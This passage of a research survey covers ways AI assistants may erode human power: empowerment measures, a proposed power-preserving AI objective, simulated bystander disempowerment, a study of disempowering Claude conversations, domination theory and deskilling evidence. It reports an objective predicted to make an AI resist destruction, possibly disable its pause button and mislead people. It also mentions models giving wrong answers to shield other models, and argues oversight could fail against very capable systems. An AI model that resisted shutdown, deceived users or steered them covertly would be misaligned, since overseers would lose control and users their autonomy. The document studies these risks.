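Now suppose she has no key, but an assistant opens the door whenever she asks. Her empowerment is still 3 bits, as if she had the key, but it would fall to 2 bits if the provider told the assistant to keep the door shut. A single measurement therefore can't distinguish her own ability from help that someone else can withdraw. To separate the two, we can compare her empowerment under the provider's best and worst behaviour. The difference, here 1 bit, is a simple measure of the provider's leverage.

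Another weakness of channel capacity is that it counts options nobody wants. A settings page with 1,024 background colours gives a user 10 bits of control, while a button that cancels her subscription gives her 1. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant told to maximise empowerment can choose an interface like the colour page over one that lets people attain every goal they might have.

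Another possible measure is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens next. It has a different flaw, which is that it can be high even when people don't get what they want. Suppose an engineer rewires a lift so that every button leads to the wrong floor. Someone who knows the wiring can still work out where each passenger wanted to go, but no passenger gets there. People can therefore have a lot of influence over what happens without attaining their goals, although a high score for attaining goals does guarantee some influence. In simulations, the same state scored best on the different measures only about half the time.

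Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest that providers could use their logs to monitor how much power users keep. Providers would measure how often users get what they want and how often users would get it by chance. If 80 per cent of people seeking a refund got one last year and 40 per cent do now, while the chance rate stayed at 10 per cent, users have lost some control. The method still requires someone to work out what each user wanted, which is easier when the user is seeking a refund than when they are seeking advice about a marriage.

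### An AI that protects human power

If human power can be measured, a developer could train an AI to preserve it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, designed such an objective. The AI doesn't try to guess what each person wants. It considers many goals a person might have and estimates *C*, the probability that she would attain each one if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her individual power is

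*I* = log₂ Σ *C*²

Someone who is certain to attain whichever of four goals she chooses has 2 bits of power. If she had only an even chance of attaining each, the sum of the squared probabilities would be 4 × 0.25 = 1, and her power, the base-2 logarithm of that sum, would be zero. Because the probabilities are squared, two reliable options give more power than four with even chances. Heitzig and Potham allow other exponents but consider 2 a natural choice.

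They then combine everyone's power into one score:

score = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the AI avoids inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a score of 1. If the AI reduces one person to 1 bit and raises the other to 10, their total rises from 4 bits to 11, but the score falls to about 0.997. With ξ = 3, if the AI takes away one person's last choice between two outcomes, no gain to seven others who started with the same choice can offset the loss.

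Heitzig and Potham analysed how such an AI would behave in several simple models. It would offer a manageable number of options, because people make more mistakes with long menus. If people gave the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, it would typically ask for confirmation once before acting. It would also make binding commitments, so that people could plan around it.

Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. The AI would usually let people pause it but would stop them from destroying it, because that would permanently deprive them of its help. If people relied on it heavily enough, it might disable the pause button too. An objective meant to protect human power could therefore produce a system that becomes harder to switch off as people depend on it more. The AI might also mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them cooperate.

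To counter dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will later act at random or even work against people. The AI would then have a reason to make sure people could manage without it. In the two-room example, it might give the woman a key instead of opening the door for her. The evidence so far consists of proofs and small models, and nobody has tested the objective on real users.

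### When helping one person costs another

An assistant can increase its user's power by reducing someone else's. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the best meeting rooms, leaving her colleagues with fewer places to meet. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) call this *bystander disempowerment*. It occurs when a bystander's actions have less influence on what happens next than they would with a comparison assistant, which in this paper acted at random.

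The researchers simulated five-by-five grids, each containing a user, a bystander, an assistant and some boxes that could block the way. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They varied what the assistant could do, testing 100 layouts for each set of abilities. The table shows how often the bystander lost power.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment (%) | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal (%) |
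|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43 | 49 |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

In some layouts, the assistant stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In others, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant never moved it because the user had no reason to go there. Neither outcome required the assistant to have a goal involving the bystander.

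More ability did not always make things worse. An assistant trained to maximise the user's empowerment did less damage when it could move any box, perhaps because it had more ways to help. By contrast, the ability to freeze someone gives the assistant direct control over that person's options, and whether it used that control depended on its training. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-serving assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the other assistant already expected the bystander to move around.

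Training the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment helped the bystander, but the user reached fewer goals. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's power in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. These bystanders followed a fixed routine, whereas real ones can complain, move or get their own assistants, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often assistants disempower bystanders in an office.

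### What happens in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude during one week of December 2025. They used a tool that lets one AI model rate and summarise conversations without researchers reading them. The model looked for three kinds of distortion:

- *Reality distortion* makes a user's beliefs less accurate, as when the assistant confirms her theory that her neighbours are spying on her.
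- *Value judgment distortion* replaces her values with the assistant's, as when it tells her that her partner is toxic and she must leave.
- *Action distortion* leads her to act against her values, as when she sends a break-up message the assistant wrote and it doesn't express what she feels.

It also rated four *amplifying factors*, which may make disempowerment more likely but aren't disempowering in themselves. The table gives approximate rates from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it.

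| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Potential for distortion** | | | |
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |
| **Amplifying factors** | | | |
| Vulnerability, such as a crisis or isolation | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment to the assistant | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
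| Reliance on it for daily life | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating it as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe potential for reality distortion is rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. Potential for distortion tended to rise with each amplifying factor.

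The ratings are rough. Anthropic used its own model to rate conversations with its assistant. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the line between moderate and severe is uncertain.

### Why the study measures potential

These rates describe conversations that *could* disempower someone. A doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what she knows about her illness, so every appointment has this potential, but a good doctor uses that control for the patient's benefit. To know whether harm occurred, the researchers would need to know what users value, which users rarely say. They also don't count every lost skill or act of deference as disempowering, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS can still go where she wants.

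In a few conversations, users revealed what happened next. About 1 in 2,000 conversations contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and about 1 in 5,500 contained signs that the user had done something that didn't fit their values. Some users had sent messages the assistant drafted and later told it things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message don't always return to tell the assistant.

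A single transcript also can't show whether the user asked a friend for a second opinion, came back every day for a year, or could have found help elsewhere. The last of these matters most because leverage depends on a person's alternatives. The closest evidence is that in about a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user seemed to have no working support from other people.

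According to Anthropic, users mostly asked for these answers and accepted them, and Claude went along rather than pushing users in a particular direction. But a person who sends whatever her assistant drafts would be easy to steer if the assistant's next version had other aims.

### Rising rates and high approval

Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations long enough to track changes over time, so the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment grew over that period, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

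More conversations about sensitive subjects can't fully explain the rise, because rates also increased within those subjects. New Claude models came out shortly before the rise, but the increase took several months. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models may also have affected the sample, because if fewer people complain about simple mistakes, a larger share of the rated conversations will be about something else.

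Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to others. Approval fell below average where users seemed to have acted against their values or replaced their own judgment with the assistant's. It stayed high where they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still thought the beliefs were true. Providers therefore can't rely on satisfaction scores to find these cases.

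Williams and colleagues' experiment suggested that training on such approval could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a *preference model*, a program that scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The model chose from up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering answers. Its choices were about as disempowering as the average reply, so it neither encouraged disempowering replies much nor reduced them.

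Researchers can also test assistants before anyone uses them. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports that models scored relatively low on supporting users' agency and thinking, especially when users were making plans. An assistant could complete a task well and still take over reasoning the user needed to do herself. Every model failed one planning criterion every time, which may indicate a problem with the scoring.

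### Asking people whether they are dependent

Surveys can measure some things that transcripts don't show. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least weekly, and 74 agreed that they were dependent on the chatbots. The researchers recruited through an online panel and a newsletter for interns, so this isn't an estimate for young adults in general.

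By the standards of existing questionnaires, most of the 74 participants would not have counted as dependent. On average, they disagreed with statements such as one saying they couldn't bear to lose access. Many of these questionnaires come from addiction research and focus on distress, whereas the participants mostly described a practical habit. They turned to a chatbot first for almost any question, used it to save effort, and handed over learning, decisions and difficult conversations to it. Only five said they used chatbots for companionship.

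Those who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week, but the length of their sessions didn't differ significantly. A limit on session length could therefore miss the dependent users. The month-long ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues found little emotional dependence, but it asked about distress and need, and people with low scores on those questions may still find it hard to work without the assistant.

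Many participants thought their abilities were fading. One programmer said their coding had begun to weaken after they shifted from writing code to reviewing it. They also described pressure to work faster, which made an hour of coding without AI seem like a poor use of time. In Emerson's terms, that pressure makes the alternative of working without AI less attractive even before the skill is lost. But the study recorded what people felt, and a test of their coding might give a different result.

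### One user under each measure

Suppose the translator has a highly capable assistant and could switch in one click to an equally good rival that already has her files and preferences. With either one, she can reliably attain 16 goals that matter to her, which is 4 bits on Heitzig and Potham's measure. With no assistant, she can reliably attain 4 goals, or 2 bits. The table compares her with someone who has the same assistant but no rival to switch to.

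| Measure | Equal rival one click away | No rival |
|---|---|---|
| Most the provider can extract, if the assistant is worth 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Performative power through changes she notices | About zero | High |
| Performative power through changes she doesn't notice | Possibly high | Possibly high |
| Goals she can attain now | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Loss if the provider withdraws the assistant | 0 bits | 2 bits |
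| Ratings of her conversations | Depend on what she asks | The same |
| Survey of dependence on chatbots | Depends on her habits | The same |

The two women differ only on measures of what would happen if the provider changed something the user could notice. If both assistants improved so that the translator could attain 64 goals, she would have 6 bits of power and would still lose nothing if one provider withdrew.

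The other rows can still reveal problems. If she asks an assistant to write every message to her husband, a classifier would flag those conversations however many rival assistants she has available. She may depend heavily on AI without depending on either company, and she would be exposed if both raised their prices together. A rival assistant protects her from a slanted answer only if she consults it.

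Researchers could measure dependence on one provider separately from dependence on AI assistants in general. They could pay volunteers to give up their usual assistant for a week, let half of them use a rival, and record what each group still managed to do. If people with a rival got less done than usual, the drop would indicate how much they depend on their usual provider. Any further drop among people without a rival would indicate how much they depend on assistants in general.

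## Does the distinction separate harmful dependence from harmless capability?

If greater capability is harmless in itself, and dependence becomes harmful when the stronger party controls what the weaker one needs, then users and regulators should worry less about how capable an AI system is than about what it or its provider controls. This claim could fail if people come to harm where nobody has leverage over them, or if they live under someone's leverage without being worse off. It would fail more seriously if a large enough gap in capability gave one party power over another without controlling anything the other needs.

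Suppose the translator's provider has treated her well for ten years. It could take up to 70 from her before she would do better elsewhere, but it has never taken anything. Whether her dependence has harmed her depends on what we count as harm.

### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that she is unfree. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) contrasts his view with what Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, the absence of obstruction by other people. Pettit imagines a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him but could at any moment. The slave has negative liberty because nobody obstructs him, but he still lives at another person's discretion. He will also probably do what he thinks his master wants, so the master controls him without interfering.

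Pettit calls this condition domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make. Freedom therefore requires both open options and "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little consequence for himself.

Interference and domination therefore do not always occur together. A passenger who unknowingly takes a stranger's favourite seat interferes with her plans but does her no injustice. An alcoholic may thank a friend who interferes by locking the drinks cupboard.

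Domination is also narrower than leverage. An electricity company has leverage over a household that has no other supplier, but it can't use that leverage at will if it needs a regulator's approval to raise prices. Pettit suggests three remedies for domination: protecting the weaker party, regulating the stronger one, and giving the weaker party new resources. For the translator, these might be a right to appeal if the provider closes her account, a cap on price rises, and an archive she can take elsewhere. None of them would make her assistant less capable, which supports the distinction.

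### A provider that never interferes

The translator's provider can interfere in how she runs her business. Whether it can do so at will and with impunity depends on her contract, the law and how many customers would leave. If it can rewrite its terms on a month's notice and no regulator objects, it resembles the kindly master. She may already turn down a violent novel because she fears translating it would get her account suspended.

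Hamilton argues that the algorithms behind social media and targeted advertising dominate people in this way. In a small example, a man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that advertisements on the couple's other devices don't spoil the surprise. He can still shop, but he has changed his behaviour to account for the algorithm. Hamilton also cites an experiment in which Facebook made people's feeds more positive or more negative, and their own posts shifted the same way. Some recent research has eased fears that such feeds radicalise people, but Hamilton holds that the companies have the power whether or not they use it.

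Hamilton doesn't think users can protect themselves by deleting their accounts. Google collects data through email and document storage, so avoiding it would mean giving up most of the internet, even at work. People who leave social media still live under politicians whom other people's feeds helped to elect. The argument about Google depends on how hard it is to switch, and it is weak for the man with the ring, who needed only a private window. The argument about politicians is harder to answer, because a better outside option doesn't protect someone from a service she has already stopped using.

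Sparks and Jayaram take nearly the opposite view of algorithms in government. Hamilton reports three reasons they give for thinking that algorithms could reduce domination: an algorithm has no will, so it can't dominate anyone; it removes officials' discretion in applying rules; and it isn't swayed by mood, hunger or pride. A woman whose benefit claim depends on a fixed, published formula doesn't have to please the official handling it.

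But they add conditions. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge its decisions, and citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials. Otherwise the algorithm may "simply transmit the will of its creators". Hamilton therefore considers the two positions compatible.

The argument that software has no will doesn't rule out domination by an AI assistant's provider, which has a will and can change the software overnight. An assistant also doesn't work like a published formula. Lazar notes that generative AI systems apply ambiguous terms of service automatically and give users no recourse. The claim that the software has no aims of its own is less certain too, now that some models have given wrong answers to protect other models' refusals.

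### Is the possibility of interference enough?

Some philosophers think Pettit's test is too broad. Lazar distinguishes three views of what freedom requires: that nobody interferes with you, that there is no risk of interference, or that nobody could interfere arbitrarily. Pettit holds the third view, while critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer emphasize interference and its risk.

Suppose two providers could each take 70 from the translator this year. The first has a 1 per cent chance of doing so and the second a 50 per cent chance, so her expected loss is 0.70 with the first and 35 with the second. If we look only at what each could do, she is equally unfree with both, which doesn't help a regulator decide which company to investigate first.

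The test also applies to much more than AI. Hamilton accepts that the same argument could apply to the *New York Times* and Fox News, but doesn't pursue it. If every institution with a large audience dominates that audience, we learn little from hearing that AI providers dominate their users.

Pettit's definition has some limits built in. A strong neighbour could knock someone down, but not with impunity, because the police would arrest him. Domination also comes in degrees, since one party dominates another *to the extent that* it meets the conditions. A provider that would lose half its customers by raising prices dominates them less than one that would lose none.

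It is also unwise to rely on low risk alone, because the translator doesn't control it. Lazar points to Twitter's change of leadership in 2022 as evidence that a platform's intentions can easily change with its owner. Her 1 per cent risk could become 50 per cent after a sale in which she had no say. The risk test can allow for this by including the chance of a sale. The two tests then disagree only about a provider that is certain never to interfere, and no company can guarantee that. It makes sense to use possibility to identify who has power over users, and risk to decide which cases are most urgent.

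### Can a capability gap be power in itself?

Pettit's remedies assume that people can tell when someone is misusing power and do something about it. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this requires "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. If an AI system were capable enough, people could no longer monitor it, contest its decisions or override them. The capability gap itself would then be the source of domination, and it would remain even if reformers rewrote the system's mandate or changed who oversees it.

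Central bankers know more about monetary policy than most legislators do, but the gap is small enough for oversight to work. Legislators have economists on their staff, can see whether inflation is on target, and can question the bank's leaders and replace them. These checks are fairly independent, so a bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a committee. Rost argues that the checks would all fail together with a radically more capable system, because each relies on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance.

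Secrecy is a different problem from being unable to understand a system. Defendants couldn't examine how COMPAS scored them because its developer claimed trade secrecy, but people could have understood the program if they had seen it. People might not understand a superintelligent system even if it were fully disclosed.

People could perhaps judge such a system by its results, as patients judge a surgeon whose technique they don't understand. Rost takes this possibility seriously and traces it to the philosopher Joseph Raz. But if a system understands the world much better than its overseers do, it could anticipate and influence the measures they use to judge it. It might also change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it.

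One objection is that a superintelligent system was bound to fail Rost's standards, because they come from democratic theory, which was written with human rulers in mind. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely meet the accountability standard, for example, while algorithmic sentencing partly fails the legitimacy standard. This shows that not every institution is bound to fail. But Rost also defines a gap as radical when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the checks to work, so the checks fail by definition once the gap is radical. How large the gap must be, and how close today's assistants are to it, remains open.

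Rost's imagined system also has official authority from the start, within a limited area such as monitoring whether countries keep to a treaty. The argument therefore shows how capability could free existing power from its limits, not that capability creates power from nothing. Legislatures might keep giving the system new tasks because it did the old ones well, or a crisis might push it beyond its mandate. In Pettit's terms, control of something people need gives the system the capacity to interfere, and the capability gap lets it do so with impunity. This is a serious amendment to the claim, because a growing capability gap can make the same amount of control more dangerous.

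### Would removing control restore the distinction?

One response is to let a very capable system advise people but not make decisions or control resources. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court set a similar limit on COMPAS, which judges may use to inform a sentence but not to determine it. Rost thinks this works because judges can still form their own view. If they couldn't assess the advice at all, they could only follow it or ignore it. If they nearly always followed it, the adviser would in effect be passing sentence, because it would still control the information they relied on.

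Rost suggests that several systems with different objectives might check one another, although this fails if they share blind spots or cooperate. It also matters whether people can check the result without understanding the reasoning. A doctor can confirm an AI's diagnosis with a biopsy, but nobody can run a country's next twenty years twice to compare two economic policies. Rost therefore suggests confining such systems to areas where people can assess the outcomes. In those areas, taking away the system's control should largely restore the distinction.

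Persuasion is a harder case because it needs only someone's attention. In the basic income experiment, a single open conversation changed people's views, although they didn't need anything the chatbot controlled and could have ignored its arguments. Persuasive skill is better seen as a capability that gives power over people directly. If we called it leverage because the chatbot controlled the information in the conversation, every good speaker would have leverage over her audience, and the distinction would no longer separate anything.

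This doesn't make the skill harmful in itself. In the book experiment, the danger came from combining the skill with someone else's aim. Leverage can increase that danger by keeping a user in the conversation or leaving her without a second source, but some of the danger remains without leverage.

A system may also regain control that has been taken away from it. A persuasive system could talk a user into giving it her passwords, and one that is good at hacking could take them. Similarly, capability cancels out of Mohseni's condition for a mutually beneficial bargain only if it doesn't make the AI more independent.

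### Five cases

The table applies the distinction to five cases. "Leverage" here means the leverage of a single system or provider.

| Case | Capability gap | Leverage | Harm | Does the distinction sort it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chess engine | Very large | Almost none | None | Yes |
| A sole medical adviser | Large | High | Possible, through error or steering | Yes, as a warning |
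| A kindly provider with locked-in users | Any size | High | No loss so far, but domination | Only if domination counts as harm |
| A persuasive assistant with easy rivals | Large in persuasion | Low | Possible, if it serves someone else's aims | No |
| Lost skill where many rivals exist | Any size | Low | Possible, when no AI is available | No |

A woman in a village whose only clinic has closed might take her symptoms to the medical adviser, an AI system that diagnoses better than her old doctor did. She is better off than before, so her dependence isn't a harm in itself. But she can't check the advice or get it anywhere else. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, point out that relying on a system for something critical is high-stakes because any fault in the system becomes a danger to the person. A wrong dose could kill her even if nobody was trying to influence her.

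High leverage therefore shows where people are exposed to harm, not where they have already been harmed. It also points to a sensible remedy, which is to give people an alternative to the system. A nurse who visited every month, for example, would make the woman less dependent on the system without making it any worse at diagnosis.

The kindly provider is harder to classify. If harm means losing money, time or opportunities, its users have not been harmed, and the distinction wrongly classifies their dependence as harmful. If living at someone's discretion is itself a harm, the classification is correct. Even under the narrower definition, identifying the dependence is useful because users can protect themselves more easily before the company changes hands.

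Being able to switch easily to a rival does little to protect people from a persuasive assistant if they don't notice that it is steering them. Losing a skill is a different case, because it can happen with the user's full knowledge and without any company doing anything to her. This case counts against the distinction only if people do lose skills by relying on AI.

### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

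The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. Zhou (2025) reviews their results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

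The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, so they had already learned the skill before they used the AI.

The decline may have other causes. Patients weren't randomly assigned to the periods before and after, and Zhou notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The later group included more men, which should have raised the detection rate because doctors find adenomas more often in men. Adjusting for patients' age and sex still left a significant decline. But the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science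 Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, classes the result as a signal, meaning it suggests a hypothesis to test.

Two other studies found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3 per cent before AI and 27.2 per cent after it. Among less experienced doctors, it was 31.9 per cent before, 39.5 per cent with AI and 36.3 per cent after. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

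Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Norwegian study could also have missed a moderate decline, because its range of uncertainty for experienced doctors includes a fall of roughly five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

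*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that installed AI in half its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the other rooms didn't decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI was installed got better. This counts against the idea that unaided skill always suffers while doctors use AI elsewhere. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of practice could have hidden a loss. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, finds the result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system.

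Trainees may be at greater risk, because they might never acquire the skill. Most trials can't show whether this happens. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined the results of randomised trials and found that none had tested doctors without AI afterwards.

Stronger evidence that AI can cause a short-term drop in unaided performance comes from outside medicine. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had access to an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had used it did worse and gave up more readily, even though wrong answers carried no penalty. One session is too short for people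 to forget fractions, so this is better evidence of lost persistence than of lost skill.

If the Polish decline is real, its overall effect on patients depends on how often doctors work without AI. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent, a gain of 8 points. If unaided detection fell by 6 points, a hospital would have to use AI in more than about 43 per cent of examinations to find more adenomas overall. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that AI had already weakened the unaided doctors in such trials. If that weakening accounted for 6 of the 8 points, the threshold would rise to 75 per cent. Experienced doctors like those in Norway, who gained nothing from AI, would have no gain to offset any loss of skill.

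None of this gives one AI company leverage over the hospital, which can buy a similar system from another. But the hospital's doctors would depend on having some AI system, and patients would suffer on a day when none was working. Someone looking only for a provider's leverage would miss that harm.

### Ends, procedure and authority

Lazar offers three standards for judging power. *Substantive justification* requires that power serve good ends. *Procedural legitimacy* requires that the powerful party use it in the right way, which means treating like cases alike, giving reasons people can understand, letting them contest decisions, and facing review and possible dismissal for persistent misconduct. *Proper authority* requires that the right people hold it. Lazar thinks good ends can sometimes outweigh the objections to one party's power over another, but that power must meet all three standards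 to answer those objections fully.

Lazar's example of missing authority comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. Apple and Google built the system that contact-tracing apps needed to work properly on most phones. They chose a design that protected privacy but couldn't support manual contact tracing by health officials. He argues that even if they struck the right balance, the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

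These standards explain what is wrong with the kindly provider better than looking for losses does. The provider serves good ends, but it fails on procedure if users can't contest its decisions. Whether it lacks authority depends on how much of people's lives it affects. Lazar holds that the more pervasive and important an institution is, the more its authority should come from the people it serves. An assistant through which most people work, shop and read the news might need its users' mandate, while a note-taking app hardly needs one.

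The standards also help with the other cases in which someone has power. A medical adviser could meet them if it gave accurate advice, explained its reasons, let patients appeal to a doctor and answered to a public health body. An assistant that secretly promotes a sponsor's books fails on procedure even if the books are good. But the standards help much less with lost skill, because a doctor may get out of practice without anyone exercising power over her. They would apply if her hospital had ordered her to use the AI.

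### Assistance as the opposite of domination

London and Heidari say that a system assists someone if it helps her live a life she values on reflection. They call domination "the antithesis of assistance". In their account, the dominating party has enough power over a person's information, circumstances or other influences on her choices to make her do what it prefers, whether or not that serves her aims.

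They express part of this mathematically. Let *M* be the set of lives open to a person that no other available life beats by her own values. Let *Q′* be the set of lives open to her after she starts using a system, and let *v* score a life on each thing she cares about. The system treats her acceptably only if

for every *b* in *M*, there is a *b′* in *Q′* such that *v*(*b′*) ≥ *v*(*b*)

This means that for each of her best lives, she must still have one that is at least as good in every respect. Assistance also requires that at least one of those best lives gets better. Because *v* has a separate score for each respect, a gain in one can't make up for a loss in another.

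Suppose the translator cares about her income and about practising her craft, and suppose that after she starts using an assistant only the last two lives in this table remain open to her:

| Life | Income | Craft |
|---|---|---|
| Before: mostly novels | 5 | 8 |
| Before: mostly manuals | 7 | 4 |
| After: mostly novels, with the assistant | 6 | 7 |
| After: mostly manuals, with the assistant | 9 | 4 |

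Her life translating manuals has improved, but neither of the new lives gives her a craft score of 8, so the assistant fails the test even though she would earn more either way. If her craft score for novels had stayed at 8, the change would have counted as assistance. A translator who cared only about income would have gained in both cases. This matches the intuition that losing a skill harms some people and not others. London and Heidari warn against reducing real lives to crude scores, and these numbers are only meant to illustrate the test.

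Their approach also works for persuasion, without any need to establish whether anyone has leverage. An assistant that persuades a reader to choose a sponsor's book regardless of her tastes is using her for the sponsor's ends, while one that argues just as skilfully for a book she will love is assisting her. Good intentions don't always excuse steering, though. If a man is about to board the wrong train, his friend may pull him back before explaining, because there is no time to explain first. An assistant that secretly steered a user towards healthier meals would have no such excuse, because it could have talked to her about her diet.

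The approach handles the kindly provider less well, because that provider may help its users every day while keeping the power to stop. Such a provider can pass the test for assistance and still dominate people in Pettit's sense, so Lazar's questions about procedure and authority remain necessary. Under either account, we also need to look for leverage, which is often easier to observe than a person's considered values.

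Another difficulty is that London and Heidari's model describes a person's options when she interacts with a system, not how her abilities and choices shape one another over a lifetime. It could therefore miss a gradual loss of skill, because each day's options might be at least as good as the previous day's, judged by what she can still do. To detect the loss, we would have to compare her skills with those she would have had after the same years without the assistant.

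The model also treats the translator's values as fixed. If months of conversation lead her to care less about her craft, the same loss of skill will look smaller when judged by her new values. Judging it by her old values would avoid this, but would also disregard any change of mind she had made freely.
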